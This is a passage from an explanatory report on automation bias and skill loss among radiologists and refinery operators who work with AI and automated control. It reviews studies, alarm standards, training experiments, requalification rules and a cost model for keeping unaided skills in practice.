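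In the simulation led by Pesapane, by contrast, breast radiologists often gave up a correct answer they had already recorded. The AI's wrong suggestions were only one category away from the correct answer, and a change that small may be easier to make than reversing a yes or no. So having radiologists record an answer before they see the AI's does not reliably protect them from wrong advice.

A stricter arrangement never shows the first readers the AI's result. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, neither the two readers nor the arbitrator could see it. If they decided against recalling a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers looked again. According to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), one prospective study of this design found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women with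 few extra recalls. A missing flag cannot mislead readers who never see the AI's result, but this arrangement saves no reading time and adds reviews.

*Beyond the First Read* (2025) describes a similar check for chest X-rays, which suggests regions to re-examine after the radiologist has finished. On simulated errors, the check found 78% of the missed abnormalities, but only 44% of its suggestions were correct. Its developers argue that this moderate precision discourages over-reliance, but it could equally lead busy radiologists to dismiss the suggestions.

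### Marks, labels and withheld answers

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether seeing where the AI flagged possible cancer helps radiologists. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer.

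In the first session, the radiologists had no AI. In the others, they saw a label, "normal" or "abnormal", which they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had chosen. The label was wrong on 12 X-rays, four with cancer and eight without. One radiologist realized the labels didn't come from an AI, so the results cover only the other five.

| Session | Cancers missed when wrongly labelled normal | Healthy patients sent for CT when wrongly labelled abnormal |
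|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label, kept on the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label, deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, kept on file | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels clearly did harm, but the evidence that boxes reduced it is much weaker. Only X-rays labelled abnormal had a box, so the radiologists never saw one on the four cancers wrongly labelled normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on other X-rays, which left the radiologists more effort for these four. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time. The sample was also small. Five radiologists read four cancers each, for a total of 20 readings, so a fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings.

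The radiologist's own findings on the image matter too. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the two readers of each mammogram saw the AI's score and marks. They changed from positive to negative 168 times, and from negative to positive only six times, compared with their readings without AI six weeks earlier. They rarely gave up findings they had rated highly suspicious.

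Readers were usually right when they dropped an uneven patch of density, as only 4 of 34 such changes involved a woman with cancer. But in 12 of the 17 cases where they dropped specks of calcium, the woman had cancer. The numbers are small, and the session with AI always came second, so some readings might have changed anyway. Still, a department could reasonably ask for another look before a reader dismisses calcium specks because the AI didn't flag them.

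Labelling which opinions come from AI also seems to help, and takes almost no effort. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected errors at a rate of 19.1% when they knew whether the first opinion came from AI or a colleague, and 13.6% when they did not.

Another option is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American hospital clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with breathing failure. For conditions that the AI got wrong, 62% of the clinicians' treatment decisions were correct without AI. Seeing its wrong answers lowered this to 50%. Replacing those answers with a message that the model "defers to you" restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians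 then left more conditions untreated than they did without AI.

Participants may have taken the missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that it could mean either that something was wrong or that nothing was. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which answers to hide. Real software would have to predict which to hide without them, and would leave some wrong answers on the screen.

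### Where to set the threshold

The threshold is the score at which software flags a scan. Lowering it leaves fewer cancers unflagged but flags more healthy people.

It also changes how radiologists read. In the cancer prevalence study, the researchers used an AI threshold that matched the specificity of ordinary screening radiologists. The AI alone had lower sensitivity (69%) and higher specificity (96%) than the study's readers, and seeing its output lowered the readers' sensitivity and raised their specificity.

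Taib's readers rejected false flags more often with AI than without it but missed more unmarked cancers, which is an argument for a low threshold. In the example given earlier, a radiologist recalled 93% of marked cancers and 39% of unmarked ones. Suppose that among 10,000 women a lower threshold marks three more cancers and 300 more healthy women. The radiologist then finds

3 × (0.93 − 0.39) ≈ 1.6 more cancers

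If the marks cause an extra 3% of those healthy women to be recalled, that is nine needless recalls, and an extra 30% would be 90.

In Bernstein's experiment, false labels raised needless follow-up by about 30 percentage points. In the double-reading cohort, second readers removed 63% of the AI's marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses. Readers are good at rejecting false flags that look obviously harmless, but a department can't assume that the others will do no harm.

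It therefore has to set the threshold using its own results. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes how researchers monitored recall rates and adjusted the threshold during a study. Each adjustment also changes how reassured radiologists should be by an unmarked scan, so they need to know about it.

### Keeping the AI's answer on file

Radiologists may follow doubtful advice because they fear how disagreeing with it would look in court. In Bernstein's experiment, they sent more healthy patients for CT when they believed the system's label would stay on file (86.0% vs. 80.5%). The difference was statistically significant but amounted to about two in 40 readings, and no radiologist faced a real lawsuit.

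Deleting the AI's answer has a serious cost, because the department can no longer find out when it misled someone. Two other ways to reduce the legal pressure have some support from mock jurors, who judged a radiologist for missing a brain bleed:

- When the AI had missed the bleed too, half of them sided with the patient. Telling them how often the AI's negative results were wrong lowered this to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).
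- When the AI had found the bleed, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 53% faulted one who had read it both before and after, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading a scan twice takes longer. It is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist from blame when the AI misses the disease. These results concern only blame, so they don't show that a second reading finds more bleeds.

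### Whether explanations help

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested two popular remedies for automation bias: explaining the AI's answer and warning people about AI. Ninety-two radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms. They could open a suggested rating for each breast, and the researchers had deliberately made 8 of the 30 suggestions wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

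Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others could also open a heatmap, or a heatmap and a chart of how features such as shape and margin had supposedly affected the rating. In a second part, radiologists who had all of these aids watched either no video or one about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference.

The study had only about 13 radiologists in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the study barely tested it. They opened the heatmap in 83% of cases, so its failure to help is more informative. In Pesapane's simulation, heatmaps roughly halved the effect of wrong advice, but readers always saw them on their third and last pass through the same mammograms.

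*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a randomised experiment in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 9 to 11 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. Heatmaps show where the software found something suspicious, so they offer little help with a cancer it overlooked.

### Automating a start-up and handing back control

A refinery start-up follows a written sequence, so software can carry out many of its steps. It can open a valve, wait for a measurement to confirm the result, then move on. Steps with a fixed order and a clear test of success are the best ones to automate. At Superior, such software could have blocked the shutdown from continuing without the steam barrier.

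A poorly chosen test can let software continue when it should stop. At Texas City, software that checked only whether liquid was leaving the tower would have continued, because a false reading showed 4,100 barrels a day going out. It would have stopped if it had compared that reading with the 20,000 barrels a day coming in.

An automated sequence can pause at the riskiest points until the operator has checked evidence that the software doesn't use, such as a local gauge. This keeps the operator informed, but the pooled experiments on degrees of automation give some reason to fear that people take over less well when the machine also chooses the actions. Automating a sequence that crews carry out once in five years also removes what little practice they had.

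Lee and Olsen recommend in PTQ that engineers first analyse what operators need to do, then base the displays, alarms and any automated procedures all on that analysis. They say well-designed graphics let new operators identify abnormal conditions about as effectively as experienced ones. A refinery could check this claim in a simulator.

Displays should also show how much of its control range the automation is using. Suppose a controller holds a level at 50% while its valve creeps from 40% open to 95% over a shift. The level looks normal, but the valve can barely open any further. A trend of the valve's position would show the problem hours before a level alarm.

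When an operator switches a loop to manual, the valve should stay where the controller left it. Switching back is harder, because a typical controller calculates the position as

valve position = gain × error + accumulated correction

The error is the gap between the measurement and its target. Suppose the operator has the valve at 40%, the error is 5 points and the gain is 2. If the controller still holds an old correction of 55 when it takes over, the valve will jump to 2 × 5 + 55 = 65%. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which the controller resets the correction to 40 − 10 = 30 as it takes over, so the valve starts at 40%.

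Bumpless transfer prevents a jolt to the process but doesn't show the operator why the valve was at 95%. When the operator takes over, the screen should therefore also show the controller's recent moves and any limits it has reached.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

The EEMUA 191 guideline sets a limit of one alarm every ten minutes in steady running and lists fewer than ten alarms as manageable in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard, ISA-18.2, lists an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. It also recommends that no more than about 1% of ten-minute periods contain more than ten alarms.

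A week has 1,008 ten-minute periods, so an operator could face ten floods a week and still meet the 1% target. If all ten came during one upset, they would last 100 minutes. A refinery should therefore look at its worst hours as well as its averages.

There is less evidence that meeting the limits helps operators catch faults. Petromidia's figures cover alarms, not faults handled. The formaldehyde experiment gave encouraging but weak evidence for its alarm filter, and a filter can also hide an important alarm. According to PTQ, ISA-18.2 calls for annual audits, which give engineers a chance to find such mistakes.

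### Taking the person out of the decision

If a person rarely catches the machine's errors, asking for their approval may only cause delay. Suppose an automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100 and an operator fails to respond 1 time in 10, independently. The chance that the unit doesn't shut down when it should is:

- 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109 if the shutdown waits for the operator's approval
- 0.01 if it acts alone
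- 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 if it acts alone and the operator can also stop the unit using separate equipment

An operator is valuable as a backup to an automatic shutdown system but does harm when the system must wait for their approval. If the system acts without approval, a faulty sensor can shut down a healthy unit, which the crew then has to restart, and start-ups are dangerous.

The strongest evidence on letting AI clear scans alone comes from a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, which applied ordinary double reading and an AI method to the same mammograms. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI labelled 19,917 examinations normal without human review, and that two radiologists read each of the rest with AI support. This reduced human readings from 62,602 to 22,768. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast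 cancers, reduces workload* reports that the method found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

The extra cancers came from the scans that people read with AI support, since nobody read the others. A department could therefore have found them without letting the AI clear any scans on its own.

The argument for letting the AI clear examinations is that another reader would add little. Suppose the AI wrongly cleared 10 cancers among the 19,917 examinations, and a single reader would catch 39% of them, as in Taib's study. The reader would find about four cancers, or one in every 5,000 readings. Ordinary double reading in the trial found one in every 316. At 25 seconds a reading, each of those four cancers would take about 35 hours to find, which radiologists might better spend on suspicious scans.

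Departments can also save a good deal of work while still having a person read every scan. In the Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, one radiologist read each low-risk examination, and the number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. The trial's lead author, Jessie Gommers, said the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

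*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that software could handle an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays alone, with a sensitivity of 97.8%. The review puts radiologists' sensitivity between 53.6% and 95.5%, depending heavily on their experience and the disease, so the comparison is rough. If 3,000 of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, the software would clear 66 of the abnormal ones as normal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that Britain has no framework for deciding who is accountable for such errors.

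The main argument against letting the AI clear scans is that the department may not notice when the AI gets worse. In the Spanish trial, radiologists also read the cleared scans as part of ordinary double reading, but in routine use nobody would. Checking a random 5% of them wouldn't help much. There were 10 cancers among the 19,917 cleared examinations, so a sample of about 1,000 would contain half a cancer on average, and only two if the AI missed four times as many. The department would need to follow up every cleared woman through a cancer registry, which takes years, and regularly test the AI on a set of known cancers.

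Clearing also means that radiologists see far fewer normal scans. Cancer becomes about three times as common in the scans they do read, at roughly 20 per 1,000 in the Spanish trial instead of 6 or 7. In the cancer prevalence study, readers were much more likely to recall healthy women when half the cases on their list were cancers. A rise to 2% should have a smaller effect, but it could be one reason why recalls went up in Spain.

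### Warning signs in routine data

Departments and refineries can watch for these problems in records they already keep. The signs in the table are reasons to investigate, but most also have innocent explanations.

| Choice | How it can go wrong | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist answers before seeing the AI | People ignore the AI, or enter a token first answer | Almost no revised answers, or ever faster first ones |
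| AI marks regions | People search only the marked places | Fewer findings outside the marks |
| Low threshold | People dismiss marks out of habit | More dismissed marks that later prove to be cancer |
| AI hides doubtful answers | People take a blank as an all-clear | Fewer findings where the AI gave no answer |
| AI clears normal scans | Missed disease stays hidden | More cancers between screening rounds in cleared women |
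| Automated start-up with pauses | Operators approve steps without checking | Approvals within a second or two |
| Fewer alarms | Engineers removed one that mattered | Upsets that began without an alarm |
| Automatic shutdown | Staff bypass it after false trips | Bypasses left on for days |

In radiology, the most useful sign of complacency is probably rising agreement with the AI combined with falling reading time. Neither is enough alone. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI saved 1.5 seconds per examination, only on those it called negative. The time saved could reflect efficiency or the start of complacency. In the cancer prevalence study, average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds while radiologists missed more cancers and wrongly recalled fewer healthy women.

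Overall agreement with the AI is a crude measure because most findings are absent and everyone agrees about those. Fogliato's two groups agreed with the AI on 91% and 89% of findings, but the gap was larger on the findings it flagged. A department should measure agreement separately for flagged and unflagged scans. It also needs a baseline, which it can get by running the AI for a few months without showing anyone the results.

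Suppose radiologists recalled 2% of the women whose mammograms the AI left unmarked during those months, and a year later they recall 0.5%. Among 20,000 such women, recalls have fallen from 400 to 100, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Most of the 300 women no longer recalled were probably healthy and better off without a recall. To find out whether some had cancer, the department has to test its radiologists on cancers the AI is known to miss.

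## Training, practice and requalification

New residents and operators have to learn to work without automation, and experienced ones have to keep skills that their daily work may no longer use. Training studies mostly cover newcomers, so the case for most ways of keeping experienced people in practice is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

### Residents who learn with AI

In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents in Brescia, Italy, scored lung damage on 150 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They rated each of six lung regions from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 18. The residents scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with a button that revealed the AI's scores, and 50 with those scores on screen from the start. Five experienced radiologists had already agreed on the right scores.

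The residents made significantly smaller errors in both AI conditions. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with the button and 0.813 with the scores always visible. When they had the button, they pressed it for 70% of the X-rays.

Eight residents who simply copied the AI would agree perfectly, so none of this shows that the residents learned anything. Savardi and colleagues did not test them without AI afterwards, which would have been necessary to measure learning.

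Savardi and colleagues looked at what happened when the AI was wrong. The experienced radiologists considered an error of up to 2 points acceptable. When the AI's error passed 2 points, the residents' errors at first grew about as fast as the AI's. Once the AI's error passed 3 points, the residents largely stopped following it. Savardi and colleagues call this resilience, but the residents were still wrong by an average of 2.88 points with the button and 2.75 with the scores always visible, both beyond the acceptable limit. Some of these X-rays may have been hard to score, and the residents did not score them without AI, so we can't tell how much of their error came from the AI.

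Trials that test people after training are more useful. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 residents learned to classify findings on breast ultrasound. Those who studied alone scored 38 on average, those who practised with diagnostic software scored 52, and those taught in person by an expert scored 54. With about four residents in each group, the two-point difference between software and expert teaching means little. The software's advantage over studying alone is more convincing, although one small trial can't show how long it lasts.

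The amount of practice probably matters too. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two trials with medical students. Training with AI improved their ability to find hip fractures, especially among those with low initial scores, but made no significant difference for chest X-rays. Students in the hip trial had practised on 100 cases, while those in the chest trial had practised on only 15 and used less accurate software.

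Evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is clearer outside radiology. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) summarises an experiment in which high school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but scored below classmates who had never used it once it was taken away. In another study, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided.

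A resident can also acquire a flawed skill that looks like real learning, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues call mis-skilling in *AI as Teammate* (2026). For example, if the AI regularly leaves certain specks of calcium unmarked, a resident might conclude that they are harmless. A test of unaided reading would reveal the error only if it included such specks.

### When to give newcomers the AI

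*Radiology AI training and assessment* lists unanswered questions in the field, including whether residents should have AI from the start of their training and whether qualifying exams should change to reflect its use. If residents trained with AI and could also use it in the exam, they might qualify without ever showing that they can read a scan alone.

Leaving the choice to residents is risky, because beginners often misjudge their own ability. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students who took histories from simulated patients and examined them, in which at least 95% overestimated their performance. Radiology residents do different work and may judge their own performance more accurately. Even so, a resident who presses the button only when unsure will not press it for a cancer they have confidently dismissed.

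Singh and colleagues report that some institutions require a minimum number of cases without AI before granting access to it, while others introduce it in stages. Both are sensible precautions, but there is no trial evidence here for either. The residents in Brescia preferred to see the AI's scores after forming their own, which would at least let them practise on every case. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests that residents may learn by comparing the AI's suggestions with the image, but may come to over-rely on the AI if they accept its suggestions passively.

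A large training programme could test whether residents should read cases unaided before they start using AI. It could randomly give half its residents AI from the first day and the other half only after, say, 1,000 unaided cases, then test everyone without AI at the end of the year. If both groups did equally well, the programme would have little reason to make residents wait.

### Teaching operators to find unfamiliar faults

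Refineries cannot rehearse every fault, so new operators have to learn to diagnose faults they have never seen. *A Fault-Finding Training Programme for Continuous Plant Operators* (Marshall and Shepherd, 1981) built on earlier experiments with Keith Duncan and others. In one of them, from 1977, three groups of trainees learned to diagnose faults from a simulated control panel. One group only practised, another was also taught how the plant worked, and the third learned rules for narrowing down the cause. All three did about equally well on faults they had practised, but the group that had learned the rules did best on new ones.

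A rule of this kind might be "if more is going in than coming out, find out where the rest is going". This is a material balance, which nobody taught the operators at Texas City. An operator can apply it to a tower, a tank or a whole unit without having seen the fault before.

The trainees in these experiments were learning to use a simulated panel, so the results apply to acquiring a skill, not preserving one. Modern plants may also be harder to diagnose. Kluge, Nazir and Manca point out in *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* that when control loops ran in the field or from small local control rooms, people could gather the information they needed with a few actions in one place. Software that continuously adjusts many loops at once makes cause and effect harder to follow. A refinery that installs it should check whether its old diagnostic rules still work.

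Bainbridge argued that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Telling people that automation can fail seems to do much less than letting them experience a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, and later excluded one. The students ran the same kind of simulated life-support system as in the experiment on wrong diagnoses described earlier. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair.

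The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During an hour of practice, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group. For the other group, it did not report two of the ten. Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 more faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

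| | Only warned | Had seen the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so they leave out two of the 23. The difference is still too large to attribute to chance.

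By the second missed fault, the warned group had nearly caught up with the others. They had learned from a single failure during the 100 minutes what the others had learned during practice. This is a good reason to arrange the first failure in training, because in a refinery or a hospital somebody could be hurt before staff learn the lesson.

But this experience did not help the students reject the aid's wrong diagnosis. About 74% followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then all of them had seen the aid miss two of the last five faults, and half had seen it miss four in total. They had learned not to rely on it to report every fault, but they still trusted its diagnoses. In both groups, students opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis.

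An earlier experiment from the same laboratory gave the reverse result. The aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, and trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but they did not check more while it was silent. The benefit was again limited to the kind of failure they had experienced. It is less clear whether the extra checking stopped people from ordering wrong repairs, which is the result a refinery would care about.

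Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that people rely on. Radiologists would practise on cancers the AI left unmarked, healthy scans it flagged and findings it misclassified. Console operators would practise with missing alarms, wrong diagnoses and automated sequences that continue when they should stop. Nobody seems to have tested this on experienced radiologists or operators. The students practised with the aid and took the test in the same session, and the effect could fade within weeks if the automation then works perfectly.

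Extra checking alone would not prevent every error. About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one necessary reading, but the other 20% had opened every necessary reading. In the later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had also opened them all. Trainers therefore have to find out whether a person skipped readings or did not understand them.

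The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, even in experts, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This mostly fits the results. More practice with an aid that works would give people no reason to check it, and experiencing missed faults did not change automation bias towards diagnoses. But even if the bias cannot be prevented, some errors might still be made rarer, and the fall from 80% to 18% is a reason to keep trying.

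### Keeping experienced staff in practice

Regular reading sessions without AI are the most obvious way to maintain radiologists' unaided skill, but so far they are only a recommendation. The three radiologists in the lung nodule study reported more nodules after three months without AI. They had stopped using AI completely, so the result can't show whether a weekly session would be enough.

The doctors in the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies followed something closer to a mixed schedule, doing some examinations with AI and some without. Unaided detection clearly fell only in Poland. If AI caused that drop, working without it part of the time did not prevent it. A department that introduces AI-free sessions therefore still needs to test whether they preserve unaided skill.

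In the UK, breast screening readers take part in a long-running test scheme called PERFORMS. They read sets of 60 difficult mammograms, then compare their answers with the correct ones and with other readers' results. This gives them far more feedback on cancers than ordinary work does, and the results can identify readers who need help. It's harder to show that the scheme preserves skill, because the screening programme expects all its readers to take part, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Scores from sets read without AI could also show whether unaided reading changes after a department adopts AI.

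Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. If that seemed laughable, she wrote, the company should provide simulator practice instead. Hands-on control lets operators practise on the real plant, but it may make the unit less stable. It also usually happens when nothing is wrong, so it gives operators little practice in finding out what has failed.

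Operators can practise handling faults on a simulator. The Chevron programme described by Zugec, Burress and colleagues is a good model for choosing upsets and scoring responses, but their account has no results showing that operators who attended kept their skills better than those who didn't. Simulator practice is therefore also a well-reasoned recommendation rather than a proven way to maintain skills. The training experiments show only that people can learn to handle simulated faults.

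Drills for a complete outage have the least evidence behind them. A radiology department could switch off its AI for a morning and check whether staff notice, whether urgent scans still reach a radiologist quickly and whether the radiologists can keep up. A refinery crew could use a simulator to practise losing its control screens, then walk through what field operators would read and do at each local gauge. Such drills mainly test whether the organisation works during an outage, and one or two mornings a year are unlikely to preserve a radiologist's ability to find small cancers.

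### Two schedules

Suppose a refinery identifies 30 upsets that its console operators must be able to handle. Each operator spends four days a year on the simulator and practises four upsets a day.

30 ÷ (4 × 4) = 1.875 years, or about 23 months

An operator would therefore practise each upset about once every two years. To practise all of them every six months, each operator would need 15 simulator days a year. The refinery could instead have operators practise the six most dangerous upsets every year. That would leave time for ten of the other 24 each year, so operators would practise each of those about every 29 months.

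Whether 23 months is too long depends on how fast the skill fades, which a refinery can measure with the repeated simulator tests described earlier. Even if it is too long, a site with 20 operators would run 320 exercises a year on this schedule, or about 11 for each upset. That is enough to show which upsets most operators handle badly.

A similar calculation for a radiologist is less encouraging. If a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 10% of them without AI, and 7 in every 1,000 women have cancer, the mammograms read without AI would include about 3.5 cancers a year on average.

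5,000 × 0.10 × 0.007 = 3.5 cancers a year

Three or four cancers are too few to show radiologists how well they read unaided. A radiologist who finds only 60% of cancers would still find three out of three about one time in five. At three or four cancers a year, a radiologist would need about 70 years to collect the roughly 250 required for the before-and-after audit in the earlier example.

The sessions might still help maintain the habit of searching the whole image, and reading 500 mammograms at 25 seconds each takes only about three and a half hours a year. The department could also run the AI in the background and show its marks after the radiologist has recorded an answer. Radiologists could then compare their reading with the AI's on every case, and the women would still get the benefit of the AI. The AI's marks can be wrong, though, and a radiologist who treated them as the right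 answer would learn to make the same mistakes.

A test set can make up for the shortage of cancers in AI-free sessions. A set of 60 mammograms with 30 cancers takes about 25 minutes to read at the same speed and contains more cancers than eight years of those sessions. A department has good reason to use both test sets and AI-free sessions.

### What the rules require

Most rules are based on how much work people do or how often they attend training, and only some require checking whether people can work without the automation.

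| Rule | Main requirement | Checks performance without the automation? |
|---|---|---|
| US mammography regulations | 960 examinations in 24 months | No |
| NHS Breast Screening Programme | 5,000 mammograms a year, plus PERFORMS | Only through PERFORMS, if taken without AI |
| US process safety management standard | Refresher training at least every three years | No |
| US nuclear operator licensing | Requalification cycle of up to 24 months, with a yearly operating test | Partly, through required manual control |
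| EU AI Act | Competent and trained people to oversee high-risk AI | No |

Neither mammography requirement distinguishes between scans read with AI and scans read without it, so a radiologist could meet the American minimum for years without reading any mammograms unaided. Fixing this need not be burdensome, because the American minimum works out at 480 examinations a year, and the 500 unaided mammograms in the schedule above would satisfy it on their own.

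The American regulations also require radiologists who have read too few mammograms to requalify before they read independently again. They must read 240 mammograms under supervision, or enough to bring their total back to 960 if that is fewer. Because the requirement depends only on the number of examinations, a radiologist who reads enough mammograms with AI would never have to requalify. A department could adopt a similar rule for people who do badly on an unaided test.

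The American process safety standard, which covers refineries, requires refresher training at least every three years to make sure operators understand and follow the current procedures. The employer must consult operators about whether they need it more often and record how it checked that they understood. The standard does not require a simulator or a test of manual takeover, so a refinery could comply with a classroom session and a written quiz.

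Britain leaves more to each site. HSE tells its inspectors to look for a structured, continuous system for managing competence, linked to the site's major accident hazards and with enough resources to maintain it. Its list of training topics includes emergency shutdown procedures. A refinery can therefore match practice to its own hazards, but an inspector has to judge whether it has done enough.

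The American rules for nuclear operators come closest to requiring what this kind of work needs. Licensed operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification cycle. They must also practise specified manoeuvres and emergencies, some every year and the rest every two years, and may use a simulator. These include controlling the feedwater by hand during start-up and shutdown. Operators who have worked too few shifts in a quarter must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before they resume their duties.

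The 23-month refinery schedule would just fit within the nuclear two-year cycle. But a legal interval doesn't measure how long skill lasts, so two years may still be too long. Nuclear plants also have fewer designs and more money for training than most refineries.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a number of practice cases, a test or an interval for requalification.

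An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 also delayed these duties, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other laws. The later date should apply to most radiology software, which counts as a medical device. Much refinery software may fall outside the high-risk rules, since the Act's list of critical infrastructure includes the supply of gas, heating and electricity but not oil refining.

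### Who pays for a skill that is rarely used

Practice costs money every year but helps only when the automation fails. Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model of this tradeoff, in which an employer decides how much to involve a worker in a task that AI usually does better. Involving the worker lowers output today but preserves skill for the future.

When the AI is working, the share of tasks completed correctly is

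α + δh(s − α)

Here α is the share the AI would get right alone, and s is the share the worker would get right alone. The worker's involvement, h, runs from 0 to 1, and δ is how strongly that involvement affects the result. When the AI fails, the worker does everything, so the share done right is s.

Suppose the AI gets 90% of tasks right, the worker gets 70% right, δ is 0.5 and the AI is unavailable 2% of the time. Full involvement would reduce the number of correct tasks by about 9.8 in every 100. With the rates of learning and forgetting from one of the model's numerical examples, it would also make the worker's skill in the next period about 6 percentage points higher than no involvement would. But that skill is needed for only 2 tasks in 100, so it adds 0.12 correct tasks. The loss is about 80 times the gain, without counting the higher wage the employer pays a more skilled worker.

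More reliable AI makes this worse in two ways. The employer needs the skill less often, and workers get less practice from failures, so they need more involvement to stay at the same level. The involvement that just preserves skill is

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where γ is the rate of forgetting, φ is the rate of learning and π is the chance that the AI fails. At the same rates, workers must be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 97% if it fails 2% of the time. This is a mathematical version of Bainbridge's argument, but it partly follows from an assumption. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most from AI that fails fairly often, and they did not estimate the rates from radiologists or operators.

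In the example, practice would pay for itself if an error while the AI was down cost about 80 times as much as an error at other times. A ratio that high is plausible in a refinery, where an ordinary mistake may waste some product but a mistake during an upset can destroy the unit. It is less plausible in breast screening, because a missed cancer does the same harm whether or not the AI was running. Because the patient bears most of that harm, a hospital that considers only its own budget will spend too little on prevention.

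Workers can also take their skills elsewhere. In one of the model's examples, workers move between two identical employers. One trains its workers fully and earns 7.465 per worker, while the other trains nobody and earns 7.732, because it benefits from skills its competitor paid for. The size of that advantage isn't a realistic estimate, because the example's AI fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, far more often than any hospital or refinery would accept. But a refinery that runs an expensive simulator programme could easily lose its operators to a neighbour that doesn't.

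Workers' ability to change jobs can also encourage training. If workers choose employers partly for what they will learn, an employer that lets its AI do everything may struggle to recruit. In the model, this competition leads employers to favour training people who are nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output less and the labour market rewards their extra skill more. An employer worried only about outages would instead train the weakest workers most. A radiology department that competes for senior staff could therefore neglect the residents who most need unaided practice.

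The model's main limitation here is that it covers only open failures, in which everyone knows the AI is down and the worker takes over. It omits silent errors, such as a cancer that the AI fails to mark, and in the model, involving a worker who is less accurate than the AI always reduces output. If radiologists catch some of the AI's errors while it is running, their involvement also has an immediate benefit. The model would then understate the value of keeping them involved, and an employer that relied on it would involve them too little.

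Requiring every employer to pay for a minimum amount of unaided practice would reduce the advantage of leaving training to competitors. Employers could also share the cost. A national set of test mammograms can serve every screening unit, so each one pays only a small part of the cost of collecting the cases. Sharing would be harder for refineries because a simulator has to match the operator's own process unit, but they could still share fault scenarios and the diagnostic rules that go with them.
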